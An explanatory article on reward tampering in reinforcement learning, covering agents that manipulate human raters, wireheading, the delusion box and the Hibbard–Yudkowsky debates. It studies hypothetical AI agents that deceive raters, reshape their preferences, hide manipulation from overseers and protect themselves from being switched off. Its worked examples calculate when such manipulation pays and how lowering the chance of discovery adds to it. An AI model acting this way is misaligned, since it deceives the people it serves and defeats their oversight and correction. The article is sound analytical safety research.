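# Reward tampering by agents that manipulate the humans who supply their reward signal

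## What does it mean to tamper with reward through the people who give it?

Reward tampering is improper influence by an artificial agent on the process that produces its reward. The concept belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward signal. The process that produces this signal often relies on people, who judge what the agent has done and give it a score. The agent can raise its score by doing better work, but also by changing what those people see, what they want or how they report their opinions.

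Take a household assistant whose owner gives it a satisfaction score between 0 and 1 every evening. The assistant is the agent, and the house, with the owner in it, is its environment. Mopping the kitchen is an action; so is sending the owner a message. The assistant's policy is its rule for choosing, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a when the environment is in state s. The score is the reward, and the horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. With one score a day and a horizon of m days, reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

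R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

The sum doesn't depend on how the assistant got each reward, so a 0.8 earned by mopping adds as much as a 0.8 earned by flattery. If only today's score counts, the assistant loses reward by spending an afternoon making the owner less fussy about dust next month. If the whole year's score counts, that afternoon could bring in many times the reward it gave up.

Textbook reinforcement learning leaves this possibility out because it assumes that the reward an agent observes always matches the true one. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. It holds well enough for a chess program, whose moves cannot change the code that decides who won. It fails in the house, where the assistant's actions can affect the owner who gives the reward.

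### Where the number comes from

People can give reward directly, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies have good reasons to train on such ratings, since users provide them for free and a system that learns from them can adapt to individual tastes.

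The more usual arrangement puts a program between the person and the agent. A developer pays people to compare pairs of answers, then trains a reward model to predict their choices. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer y a number r(y), and the predicted probability that a person picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Equal numbers give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives a probability of about 88%. The agent then trains to score highly on r, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers this method and two others, in which the reward comes from another AI model or from an automatic checker such as a software test.

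The observed reward, the number the agent receives, can differ from the intended reward, the number it would receive if the process measured what its designers wanted. Wang and colleagues write the gap as Δ = r* − r̃, intended minus observed. If the owner would give 0.5 with a full view of the house, and the assistant receives 0.9, then Δ is −0.4. For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define r* as the user's satisfaction according to the idealized preferences the user had before any manipulation. A designer can stipulate those preferences in a simulation, but r* is hard to determine for a real owner because nobody can observe them directly.

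If developers collect all the human judgements before the agent starts to act, the agent may still find errors in the reward model, but it has no live rater to influence. Kumar and colleagues expect realistic deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which gives the agent that opportunity again. Ongoing feedback is still useful because when an agent finds high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted, a person can mark it down. But it also gives the agent a chance to influence the person correcting it.

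### The reward channel, link by link

The owner is a rater, a person whose judgement, score or reaction supplies an agent's reward. The reward channel is the whole path from the state of the house to the number the assistant receives. It runs through the owner, including what she sees of the house, what she wants from it and what she reports. An assistant that works honestly changes the house and affects the later steps only through that change.

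The assistant can easily manipulate what she sees, for example by pushing the laundry into a wardrobe or sending her photographs of the one tidy corner while she is at work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes a real case from earlier research, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it only appeared to have grasped the object.

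Interference with what the owner wants is harder to spot. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that gets its user addicted to games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. In the house, an owner who used to care about the garden and a cooked dinner might come to care mostly about the next episode of a show. Her rating of 0.9 would then be sincere and based on an accurate view of the house, so an auditor who checked her eyesight and honesty would find nothing wrong.

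The score a user reports can change even if what she wants does not. For example, the assistant might ask for the score just after dessert, or not ask on bad days. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019; revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors) describes a hypothetical robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, then asks which she would like. The paper also describes a hypothetical city government run by an AI that learns citizens' preferences through a web form. The AI discovers that it can fill in the form itself and soon approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them.

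At the last link, the assistant bypasses the rater and overwrites the reward directly. Africa and Ting tested a simple version by letting two small language models grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the model graded itself in response to the same prompt but an outside measure of quality set the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B in the first condition raised its reward to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. Part of that gap is ordinary overconfidence, since grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they did. The extreme case is the delusion box, a thought experiment in which a device lets an agent rewrite all its own inputs, including its reward.

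### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and in reward tampering, it modifies that process. An assistant that never cleans upstairs is gaming its reward when the owner's score sheet covers only the ground floor. It is tampering if the sheet had questions about upstairs and the assistant got them removed.

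Their running example is a small grid in which an agent moves objects to a goal area, for +1 per diamond and −1 per rock. Two floor tiles hold those values, and each value changes sign when the agent stands on its tile. The plan with the highest reward is to step on the rock tile, which makes each rock worth +1, and then deliver both rocks and diamonds. The agent has changed the rules rather than misunderstood them.

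The most important distinction within tampering for human raters is between wireheading and feedback tampering. In wireheading, the agent seizes the reward signal directly, as when the assistant edits the file that stores its scores. In feedback tampering, the agent manipulates the people or the data from which the reward is learned, so it needs the owner to keep giving scores.

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it did energetically. X-rays suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, but nobody definitively verified its location, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. Rats will choose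 such stimulation over food and water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*. The analogy to AI is limited because the experimenters gave the rat its shortcut, while an AI agent would normally have to find one. In one experiment, language models rewrote their own reward functions, but less than one percent of the time and after training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

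Researchers use the terms "wireheading" and "reward tampering" differently. In the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), wireheading means rewriting the source code of the reward function. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process, which would include the hidden laundry. Wang and colleagues list reward tampering among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking in general. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, and calls that boundary "necessarily fuzzy". Everitt and Hutter have a separate category for tampering with the reward function's input, such as gluing a picture in front of a camera. When the judge is a person, her eyes serve as the camera, so this category overlaps with feedback tampering.

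The most substantive disagreement is over the word "tampering". Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, and the chatbots learned, among other things, to claim that a failed booking had gone through. This looks like feedback tampering as Everitt and Hutter describe it, because the chatbot manipulates users into giving feedback that helps it and not them. Williams and colleagues prefer "feedback gaming". They think "tampering" suits cases where the manipulation goes deeper and lasts longer, for example by changing a person's preferences or values. A user who presses thumbs-up because they believe a lie about a flight still has the same preferences and values. Williams and colleagues grant that the mathematics would allow either description.

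But not all of Everitt and Hutter's own examples meet that standard. In one version of their grid, the agent can learn what its user values by visiting an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything. Visiting the fool counts as feedback tampering, even though it changes only the reward function that a reward model builds from the fool's answer, and not the fool. Williams and colleagues used the simulated user's rating directly as the reward, so there was no separate reward model for a bad answer to corrupt. The two groups therefore disagree less about manipulation than about what belongs to "the process that computes reward". A single lie can modify the process if it includes a learned reward model, but if the process is only the person, the same lie exploits her without changing her.

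The distinction still matters because a lasting change keeps inflating the reward. Kumar and colleagues built it into a simulated world that stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks. Suppose the base block stands at 0 and the day's true reward is 0.4, so the system places the other block, the offset block, at 0.4. If the agent pushes the offset block to 0.9, it reads a reward of 0.9, but only until the system next writes a value and puts the block back. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −0.5, it also reads 0.9, but the system keeps measuring from the base block's old position, so every later reading is 0.5 too high as well. Lying about the laundry is like pushing the offset block, while changing what the owner wants is like pushing the base block.

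Nobody could use the scores alone to distinguish tampering with the function that computes feedback from corrupting its output at every step. Kumar and colleagues note that the two are no different if the agent observes the same numbers. A lasting change to a person's preferences is not necessarily improper. For example, an assistant that teaches its owner to cook will change what she wants for dinner. Where legitimate influence ends is a separate dispute.

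### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and Hutter analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and what affects its reward. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a circle for some fact about the world, and a diamond for the reward. A solid arrow means one thing causally influences another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the fact the arrow comes from when it makes that decision.

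A small diagram can represent the house example. A square on the left stands for the assistant's action today, and a diamond on the right stands for tomorrow's score. Two circles sit between them, the upper one for the state of the house and the lower one for what the owner wants. Solid arrows run from the square to both circles and from both circles to the diamond, so the action can affect the reward through the house or through the owner's wants. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, uses a diagram of the same shape for its grid, with the path the agent is meant to use in green and the path through the reward function in red.

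Anything on a directed path from an action to the reward is a possible instrumental goal, meaning that the agent can bring it about and may raise its reward by doing so, whether or not its designers wanted that. The action must affect the thing, and the thing must affect the reward. The assistant could mow the neighbour's lawn, but it has no reason to if no arrow leads from that lawn to the score. The owner's upbringing is not a possible goal either, because although it shapes her scores, nothing the assistant does now can change it.

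Suppose the assistant asks which plants need water, and the answer affects the score only through a dotted arrow into the assistant's later decisions. The assistant's only reason to influence the answer is then to make it more informative. The owner's wants, however, affect the score without passing through any of the assistant's decisions, so the assistant can gain by pushing them in a particular direction. This is the formal counterpart of the difference between asking someone what she wants and persuading her to want something.

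If a diagram is accurate and contains no path through the owner's wants, then changing those wants is not an instrumental goal. If there is such a path, Everitt and Hutter say only that the agent "may" have an incentive to tamper, and they note exceptions, such as a reward function that already gives every state the maximum. For example, an assistant whose owner writes down 1 every evening no matter what happens has nothing to gain by changing her wants, even if the diagram contains a path through them. The analysis concerns what an agent would gain from doing, which the paper takes as a guide to behaviour in the limit of increasing capability. What a particular agent does also depends on its training algorithm, its data and the random seed.

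## Why would an agent change people instead of serving them?

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to change people if it expects that changing them would bring it more reward. Marcus Hutter raised this possibility in 2005. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should get their reward from human happiness, but conceded in 2012 that his idea had this flaw.

### Hutter's remark and Dewey's objection

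Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but it shows where reward maximisation leads when nothing limits learning or planning. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's book (pp. 238–239) discusses the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI rewarded by humans, may manipulate or threaten them to increase its reward. Hutter's reason was that "every intelligence superior to humans is capable of manipulating the latter."

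In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines the condition of its battery and body with rewards and punishments from a teacher. He thought the robot would probably not "take drugs", his phrase for hacking its reward system, because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. He also asked whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. The prospect of death would not deter it from that, because it could still charge its battery after frightening the teacher.

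In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) used this worry to object to reinforcement learning in general. He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People have other goals, so a very capable agent of this kind will often come into conflict with them. Dewey instead proposed the value learner, an agent that starts out unsure what it should maximise and has a rule for what counts as evidence about it.

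If people supply that evidence, the problem can come back. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes an AI that flags every 9 in a set of handwritten digits and updates its idea of success from human corrections. The essay's test uses an imaginary button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected value for the AI, the design has a problem, even though the AI only flags pictures. An agent that judges its plans by the corrections it will receive afterwards would have reason to press a button that made people approve of every flag.

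### Hibbard's proposal and the bliss drug

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines love for all humans as their basic motive. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he expected a superintelligent machine to find the loopholes. Under his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned ability into more complex machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

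He saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, because their deaths would raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each child and puts her energy into those who need it most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), argued with Hibbard about this for years, mostly on mailing lists. In the thread *FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. The following May, in a thread called *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Durant Schoon (2003) worried about an invasion of microscopic "bliss-bots" that would drug everyone into contentment. Hibbard (2003) replied that brain chemicals give only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn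 this. He also thought people would stay "in the loop", so they could always use their reactions to protect their own interests.

Later that month Hibbard (2003) drafted a regulation requiring any learning machine above a certain computing power, which he guessed at 10¹⁵ operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Yudkowsky answered that "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, and quintillions of tiny mannequins would both satisfy this rule. He added that the machine would appear to work well until it could replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight.

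In his response, Hibbard (2003) wrote that an intelligent mind would come to connect happiness with family life, shelter, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with drug addiction, among other things. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and had never considered giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This is a good answer to the objection that a machine might give people a drug that wears off or ruins their lives. But it depends on the machine planning for the long term, and such a machine has more reason to look for lasting changes to people.

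Hibbard had already described such a change as a benefit in a message of 26 May 2003, where he hoped that machines would speed up the evolution of human values. For example, an AI would learn that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones and would promote tolerance. The same argument explains why an AI would manipulate people. It changes what they value because the changed people bring it more reward, and nothing in the reward limits it to changes that Hibbard would have liked.

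### Smiley faces

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. In the example, designers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and use it as a superintelligent machine's source of reward. If the network also counted tiny pictures of smiley faces, the machine might fill the galaxy with molecular ones. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a person.

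In the mailing-list thread *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that it is easy to get a machine to tell two things apart, but difficult to get it to classify them as its designers would. He illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he warns may not be true when he retells it in *Magical Categories*. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a planet, trained on the same examples, would have failed in the same way.

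The trainers also could not count on fixing the mistake later. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an earlier message that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can mark them as wrong. By the time it can make them, it makes so many that they outweigh any frowns from its trainers.

Hibbard had two answers. First, he pointed out in his opening message in the thread (2006) that he had replaced the hard-wired recogniser in 2004. In the newer design, the machine keeps learning what humans and their happiness look like, and it is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Second, Hibbard (2006) argued that people broadly agree about what a human is, so a sufficiently intelligent machine that is reinforced for agreeing with them will learn the same classification.

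Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone doesn't settle how a machine classifies new cases, and that good behaviour from a weak machine is poor evidence about a strong one. Hibbard was right that the smiley faces depend on a particular mistake by the recogniser, which better training might remove. But in his new design, the meaning of happiness follows people's current agreement, so a machine can change that meaning by changing the people.

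### The error Hibbard conceded

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his proposal was flawed because the AI would modify humans so that it could "more easily give them" long-term life satisfaction. He credited Hutter and Dewey with identifying the general problem. He still thought the smiley-face argument against his proposal was mistaken, and called it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

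This error can occur even if the recogniser identifies every human correctly and measures satisfaction perfectly, because the machine would still earn more reward from people who were satisfied with less. An exchange from 2006 shows why Hibbard's earlier defence missed it. Robin Lee Powell had suggested that a machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that such people would not count as satisfied with their lives, because satisfied people are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation. That reply rules out the permanently stimulated patient but not someone who has all those things and has also lost most of her ambitions.

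Powell also said he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard answered that people express their emotions partly through what they say, so the machine would take it into account. But if the machine can change what people want, it can also change what they say they want.

Yudkowsky had come close to this point as well. The bliss drug in his 2003 example worked by changing the person. In *Magical Categories*, he grants Hibbard a perfect concept of a human smile and still expects a superintelligence to wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then mass-produce them. Hibbard's note doesn't credit him with either example.

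The mathematics of the conceded error is simple. Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, considers an agent that scores a possible future by asking how much each person in it would value her life there. In simplified notation, one person's contribution is

u_later(h_later)

where h_later is her life in that future and u_later is the set of values she would then have. The agent can raise this number by improving h_later, which is the service its designers want, or by altering u_later until the same life scores higher. If the score covers everyone alive in the future, the agent can also create people whose values are easy to satisfy.

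### The argument in five premises

The argument that runs from Hutter to Hibbard's note comes down to this:

1. The agent chooses the plan that it expects to bring the most reward.
2. That reward depends on what raters see, want or report at the time they give it.
3. The agent can change what they see, want or report, and can predict how this would affect its reward.
4. The agent's horizon is long enough to include the payoff.
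5. Over that horizon, changing the raters brings more reward than serving them as they are, even after the cost of changing them and the risk that somebody notices.

The agent will therefore change the raters, even if it has no malice and its reasoning is sound. Preventing this requires making at least one of the premises false.

One objection to Premise 1 is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Richard Loosemore's criticism is also best read as an attack on this premise. His *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI that must maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code, and does so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check its plans with the programmers would rewire them without first asking permission. That is a fair question about an AI whose first rule is to ask,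 but such an AI is no longer maximising their satisfaction. The example therefore leaves the argument about maximisers intact, though it does show that designers have options other than building a maximiser.

Several safeguards are meant to make premise 2 false. In Hibbard's later designs, the agent judges possible futures by the values people had before it acted. Uninfluenceable learning has a similar aim and prevents the agent's actions from changing the expected result of learning what people want. With decoupled feedback, people rate a different action from the one the agent has just taken, so the action taken cannot corrupt its own score.

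Some safeguards are meant to make premise 3 false, either by limiting what an agent can do or say to its raters or by leaving its influence on them out of its predictions. That premise becomes harder to deny as agents become more capable. The post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* observes that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give a person almost any set of values. Myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate or near-term reward, is aimed at premise 4. Monitoring and penalties are aimed at premise 5, which can also be false without any safeguard because some people are easy to serve and hard to change.

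### Ways to change a rater

The means that these authors mention differ a good deal in how much power they require.

- Threats change what a rater reports and leave her wants alone. Bribes can do the same: the household assistant could offer to keep a secret in return for a perfect score.
- Deception changes what she believes about the agent's work or its intentions. Yudkowsky's machine practises it when it behaves well only because it is still too weak to win.
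- Making existing people easier to please can involve drugs, surgery or a gradual lowering of expectations. A drawing in Hibbard's 2014 book shows an AI that helps a man and later operates on his brain, so that the reward keeps coming whether it helps him or not.
- Creating new people who are easier to please works if the reward counts whoever exists later. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, lists this beside the modification of existing people.
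- Removing dissatisfied people works if the reward is an average, as Hibbard noticed in 2001.
- Replacing the rater altogether, with mannequins or molecular smiley faces, works if the recogniser accepts the substitute.

The last three need enormous physical power. An agent that only exchanges messages with people can still threaten them, deceive them, and lower their expectations.

### When does lowering expectations pay?

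Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 0.7 a day for serving its owner well. It could instead spend 10 days lowering her expectations, perhaps by doing mediocre work and telling her that other households have it worse. Its reward would drop to 0.4 a day during that time, but afterwards she would be so easily pleased that it would receive 0.95 a day for ordinary work.

Over a horizon of m days, with m greater than 10, the two plans bring in

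serving: 0.7m

changing: (10 × 0.4) + 0.95(m − 10) = 0.95m − 5.5

The two totals are equal when 0.25m = 5.5, so at m = 22 both are 15.4. If the assistant changes the owner, it loses 0.3 a day for 10 days, a total of 3, and then needs 12 days at an extra 0.25 a day to recover the loss. With a horizon shorter than 22 days, it gets more by serving her. Over 100 days, it gets 89.5 by changing her, compared with 70 by serving her.

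Many agents have no fixed horizon and instead discount the future, multiplying the value of a reward by a factor γ for each day they have to wait. With these numbers and no end date, changing the owner yields more discounted reward if 0.4 + 0.55γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.7, which means γ above about 0.94. Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1 so that an agent considers the long-term consequences of its actions for people. Such a γ gives an assistant reason to fix the roof before winter, but also reason to change the owner's standards.

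The owner might notice the manipulation at the end of day 10, with probability p. If she then recovers her old standards and keeps the assistant, it goes back to getting 0.7 a day and finishes the 100 days with 67, only 3 less than if it had served her all along. Its expected total from trying to change her is then 89.5 − 22.5p, which is more than the 70 it would get from serving her unless p is above about 87%. If she switches the assistant off instead, it finishes with 4. The expected total is then 89.5 − 85.5p, and a 23% chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

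| What the owner does if she notices on day 10 | Chance of discovery needed to deter, 100 days | Chance needed, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers her standards and keeps the assistant | 87% | 99% |
| Switches the assistant off | 23% | 26% |

Correction alone is therefore a weak deterrent for a patient agent, because a failed attempt loses it so little reward. Repeated checks help. If the owner has the same chance of noticing the manipulation on every day after day 10, and recovers her standards when she does, the assistant stops gaining from the attempt once that chance reaches about 8.3% a day, or one in twelve. At 5% a day, its expected reward from manipulation over 100 days is about 72, slightly more than the 70 from honest service. At 10%, it is 69.5.

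So far we have treated the chance of discovery as fixed, but the assistant may be able to lower it. Reducing this chance by ten percentage points is worth 2.25 to the assistant if the owner would merely correct it, and 8.55 if she would switch it off. The threat of being switched off deters more manipulation, but it also gives an assistant that manipulates her anyway more reason to hide it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an agent that expects people to stop its tampering also has a reason to make sure they can't switch it off. Until it could do that, it might serve them well to avoid suspicion. The paper calls this scenario speculative and acknowledges that AI may not yet have the intelligence or the means to overpower humanity, but argues that relying on that to remain true is dangerous.

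## What is the delusion box, and which agents would use it?

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. An agent with a delusion box could get a perfect score more easily than by changing a rater, which takes time and can fail. The paper compares four kinds of agent and concludes that three would use the box constantly, including the one that maximises reward.

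### The box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau split the world outside the agent into an inner environment, where all the ordinary events happen, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts. When the household assistant mops the floor, that part of its action goes to the inner environment. The other part is a program d, which the box runs. If the inner environment sends out the observation e, the agent receives, in simplified notation,

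o = d(e)

At first d passes everything through unchanged. The assistant could replace it with a program that outputs a score of 1 whatever the owner enters, and the assistant would then read 1 every evening. Nothing in the inner environment has access to this program. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, so it has to discover it by exploring.

All four agents learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they count as utility and when they count it. Here ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs consistent with the agent's history h of actions and observations.

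| Agent | Utility | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, with half the weight for each further step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it correctly predicts its next input; otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
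| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the history rules out more programs | One step, m steps ahead |

### The threshold for the reward-maximiser

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the least reward the agent could expect from using the box with the most it could expect from not using it.

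If it uses the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so it can expect at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't, so it can expect at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

Using the box is certainly better once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r)

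With r = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. An agent that does better by honest work needs to be more certain, and with r = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.91.

The agent switches no later than this and may well switch earlier, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. If the assistant expects a reward of 0.6 from honest work whether or not there is a box, and nothing from trying to use a box that isn't there, it switches once P is above 0.6. If it can try the box while it mops, without losing any reward, any probability above zero is enough.

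Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. The threshold therefore describes what an agent would do once it had good evidence of a box, but not how it would get that evidence. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them come with full proofs.

### Agents without a reward signal

Removing the reward signal doesn't stop an agent from using the delusion box. Suppose a goal-seeking robot's goal is to see a finished wall. Building the wall would take 10 steps, while the box could show the robot a finished wall in 3. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so the real wall is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and the fake one at least P × 2⁻³, where P is the probability the robot assigns to the box working. The robot uses the box if P is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

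The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because a world it controls is easier to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior probability, so an agent needs roughly log₂(1/ρ) mistakes to settle on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ. Suppose all the worlds with a box have a combined prior of 1/16, and the actual world has a prior of 1/1,024. The agent then needs about 4 mistakes to learn that there is a box and about 10 to learn how the world behind it works. So the agent will learn about the box first, program it to send only zeros, and never make another mistake.

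These two agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but note that, unlike the human, it can still reason and receive information about the world. For example, an assistant that had fixed its reward at 1 could still see someone walking towards its off switch.

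### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility when its observations rule out programs that might have described the world. A signal that it wrote itself can't do that, because every world with a box would show it the same signal. With the numbers above, ρ(h) could never fall below 1/16. The agent can bring ρ(h) down towards 1/1,024 by observing the inner environment instead.

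Ring and Orseau make this argument for an idealised version that already knows the true environment when it predicts the results of its actions, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it might still try the box.

The utility function is flawed because it favors improbable histories, so the agent treats a source of random noise as an endless supply of discoveries. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this problem for agents that seek high entropy, meaning unpredictable inputs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, put a tile that emits random signals next to the starting position in a small grid. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly. A third agent, whose utility was the expected change in its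 own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. Ring and Orseau's agent would presumably also get stuck on a delusion box that could generate true randomness, though the later definition of knowledge would fix this.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But such an agent seems a poor choice for anyone who wants work done, because it would have reason to study its owner but not to do tasks for her, such as cooking dinner.

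### How maximising reward turns into survival

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

In a simple case, the agent's code either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and sets the delusion box to output a reward of 0. While intact, the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Because both agents look equally far ahead, the best policy for one is also the best policy for the other.

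Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the owner finds the box and replaces the assistant's code. At the maximum reward of 1 per day, the assistant's expected total over 100 days is about 63. If it could reduce the chance of this to 0.1% a day, the expected total would rise to about 95. Cleaning the house better would not increase its reward, because it already receives the maximum every day it remains intact. The owner's opinion of its work no longer affects its reward, so she matters to it only because she might interfere.

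The strict equivalence applies to an optimal agent with only two possible programs, but Ring and Orseau argue that real reinforcement learners with a box could behave the same way "under reasonable circumstances". The other agents also have some reason to protect themselves. Before using the box, a goal-seeker might look for safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice because learning about threats means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but it can't reduce its task to survival because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything.

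### Fake diamonds on the camera

A real agent is unlikely to find a device that rewrites all its inputs on command, but it may find ways to interfere with one sensor. Everitt and Hutter restate the delusion box as tampering with the inputs of the reward function. The function itself stays the same and receives false information. If S is the state of the world and Θ the condition of the sensors, then the observation is

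O = O(S; Θ)

and the reward depends on O. Some changes in Θ are normal, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing Θ outside the range that the designers intended.

The example is another version of the grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays in the same position in that view as the agent moves. Another tile adds fake rocks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake object, all of them disappear. The agent gets the highest reward by adding four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was.

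In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the action through Θ and the observation to the reward, so tampering may be an instrumental goal. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, tampering with it also makes it harder for the agent to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tamper with that one and still navigate. A human rater's eyes are likewise separate from the agent's sensors, so the agent can deceive the rater without impairing its own observations.

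Small simulations support the prediction that capable reward-maximisers use a delusion box they know about. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, ran an approximation of AIXI in grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide, each with a blue tile that acted as a delusion box. In one version, stepping on the tile set every later reward to about 10¹⁶, and in another it made the agent see gold wherever it went. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. The agents knew from the start where everything was except the ordinary reward dispenser, so the experiment is better evidence about whether agents use a delusion box than about whether they can discover one.

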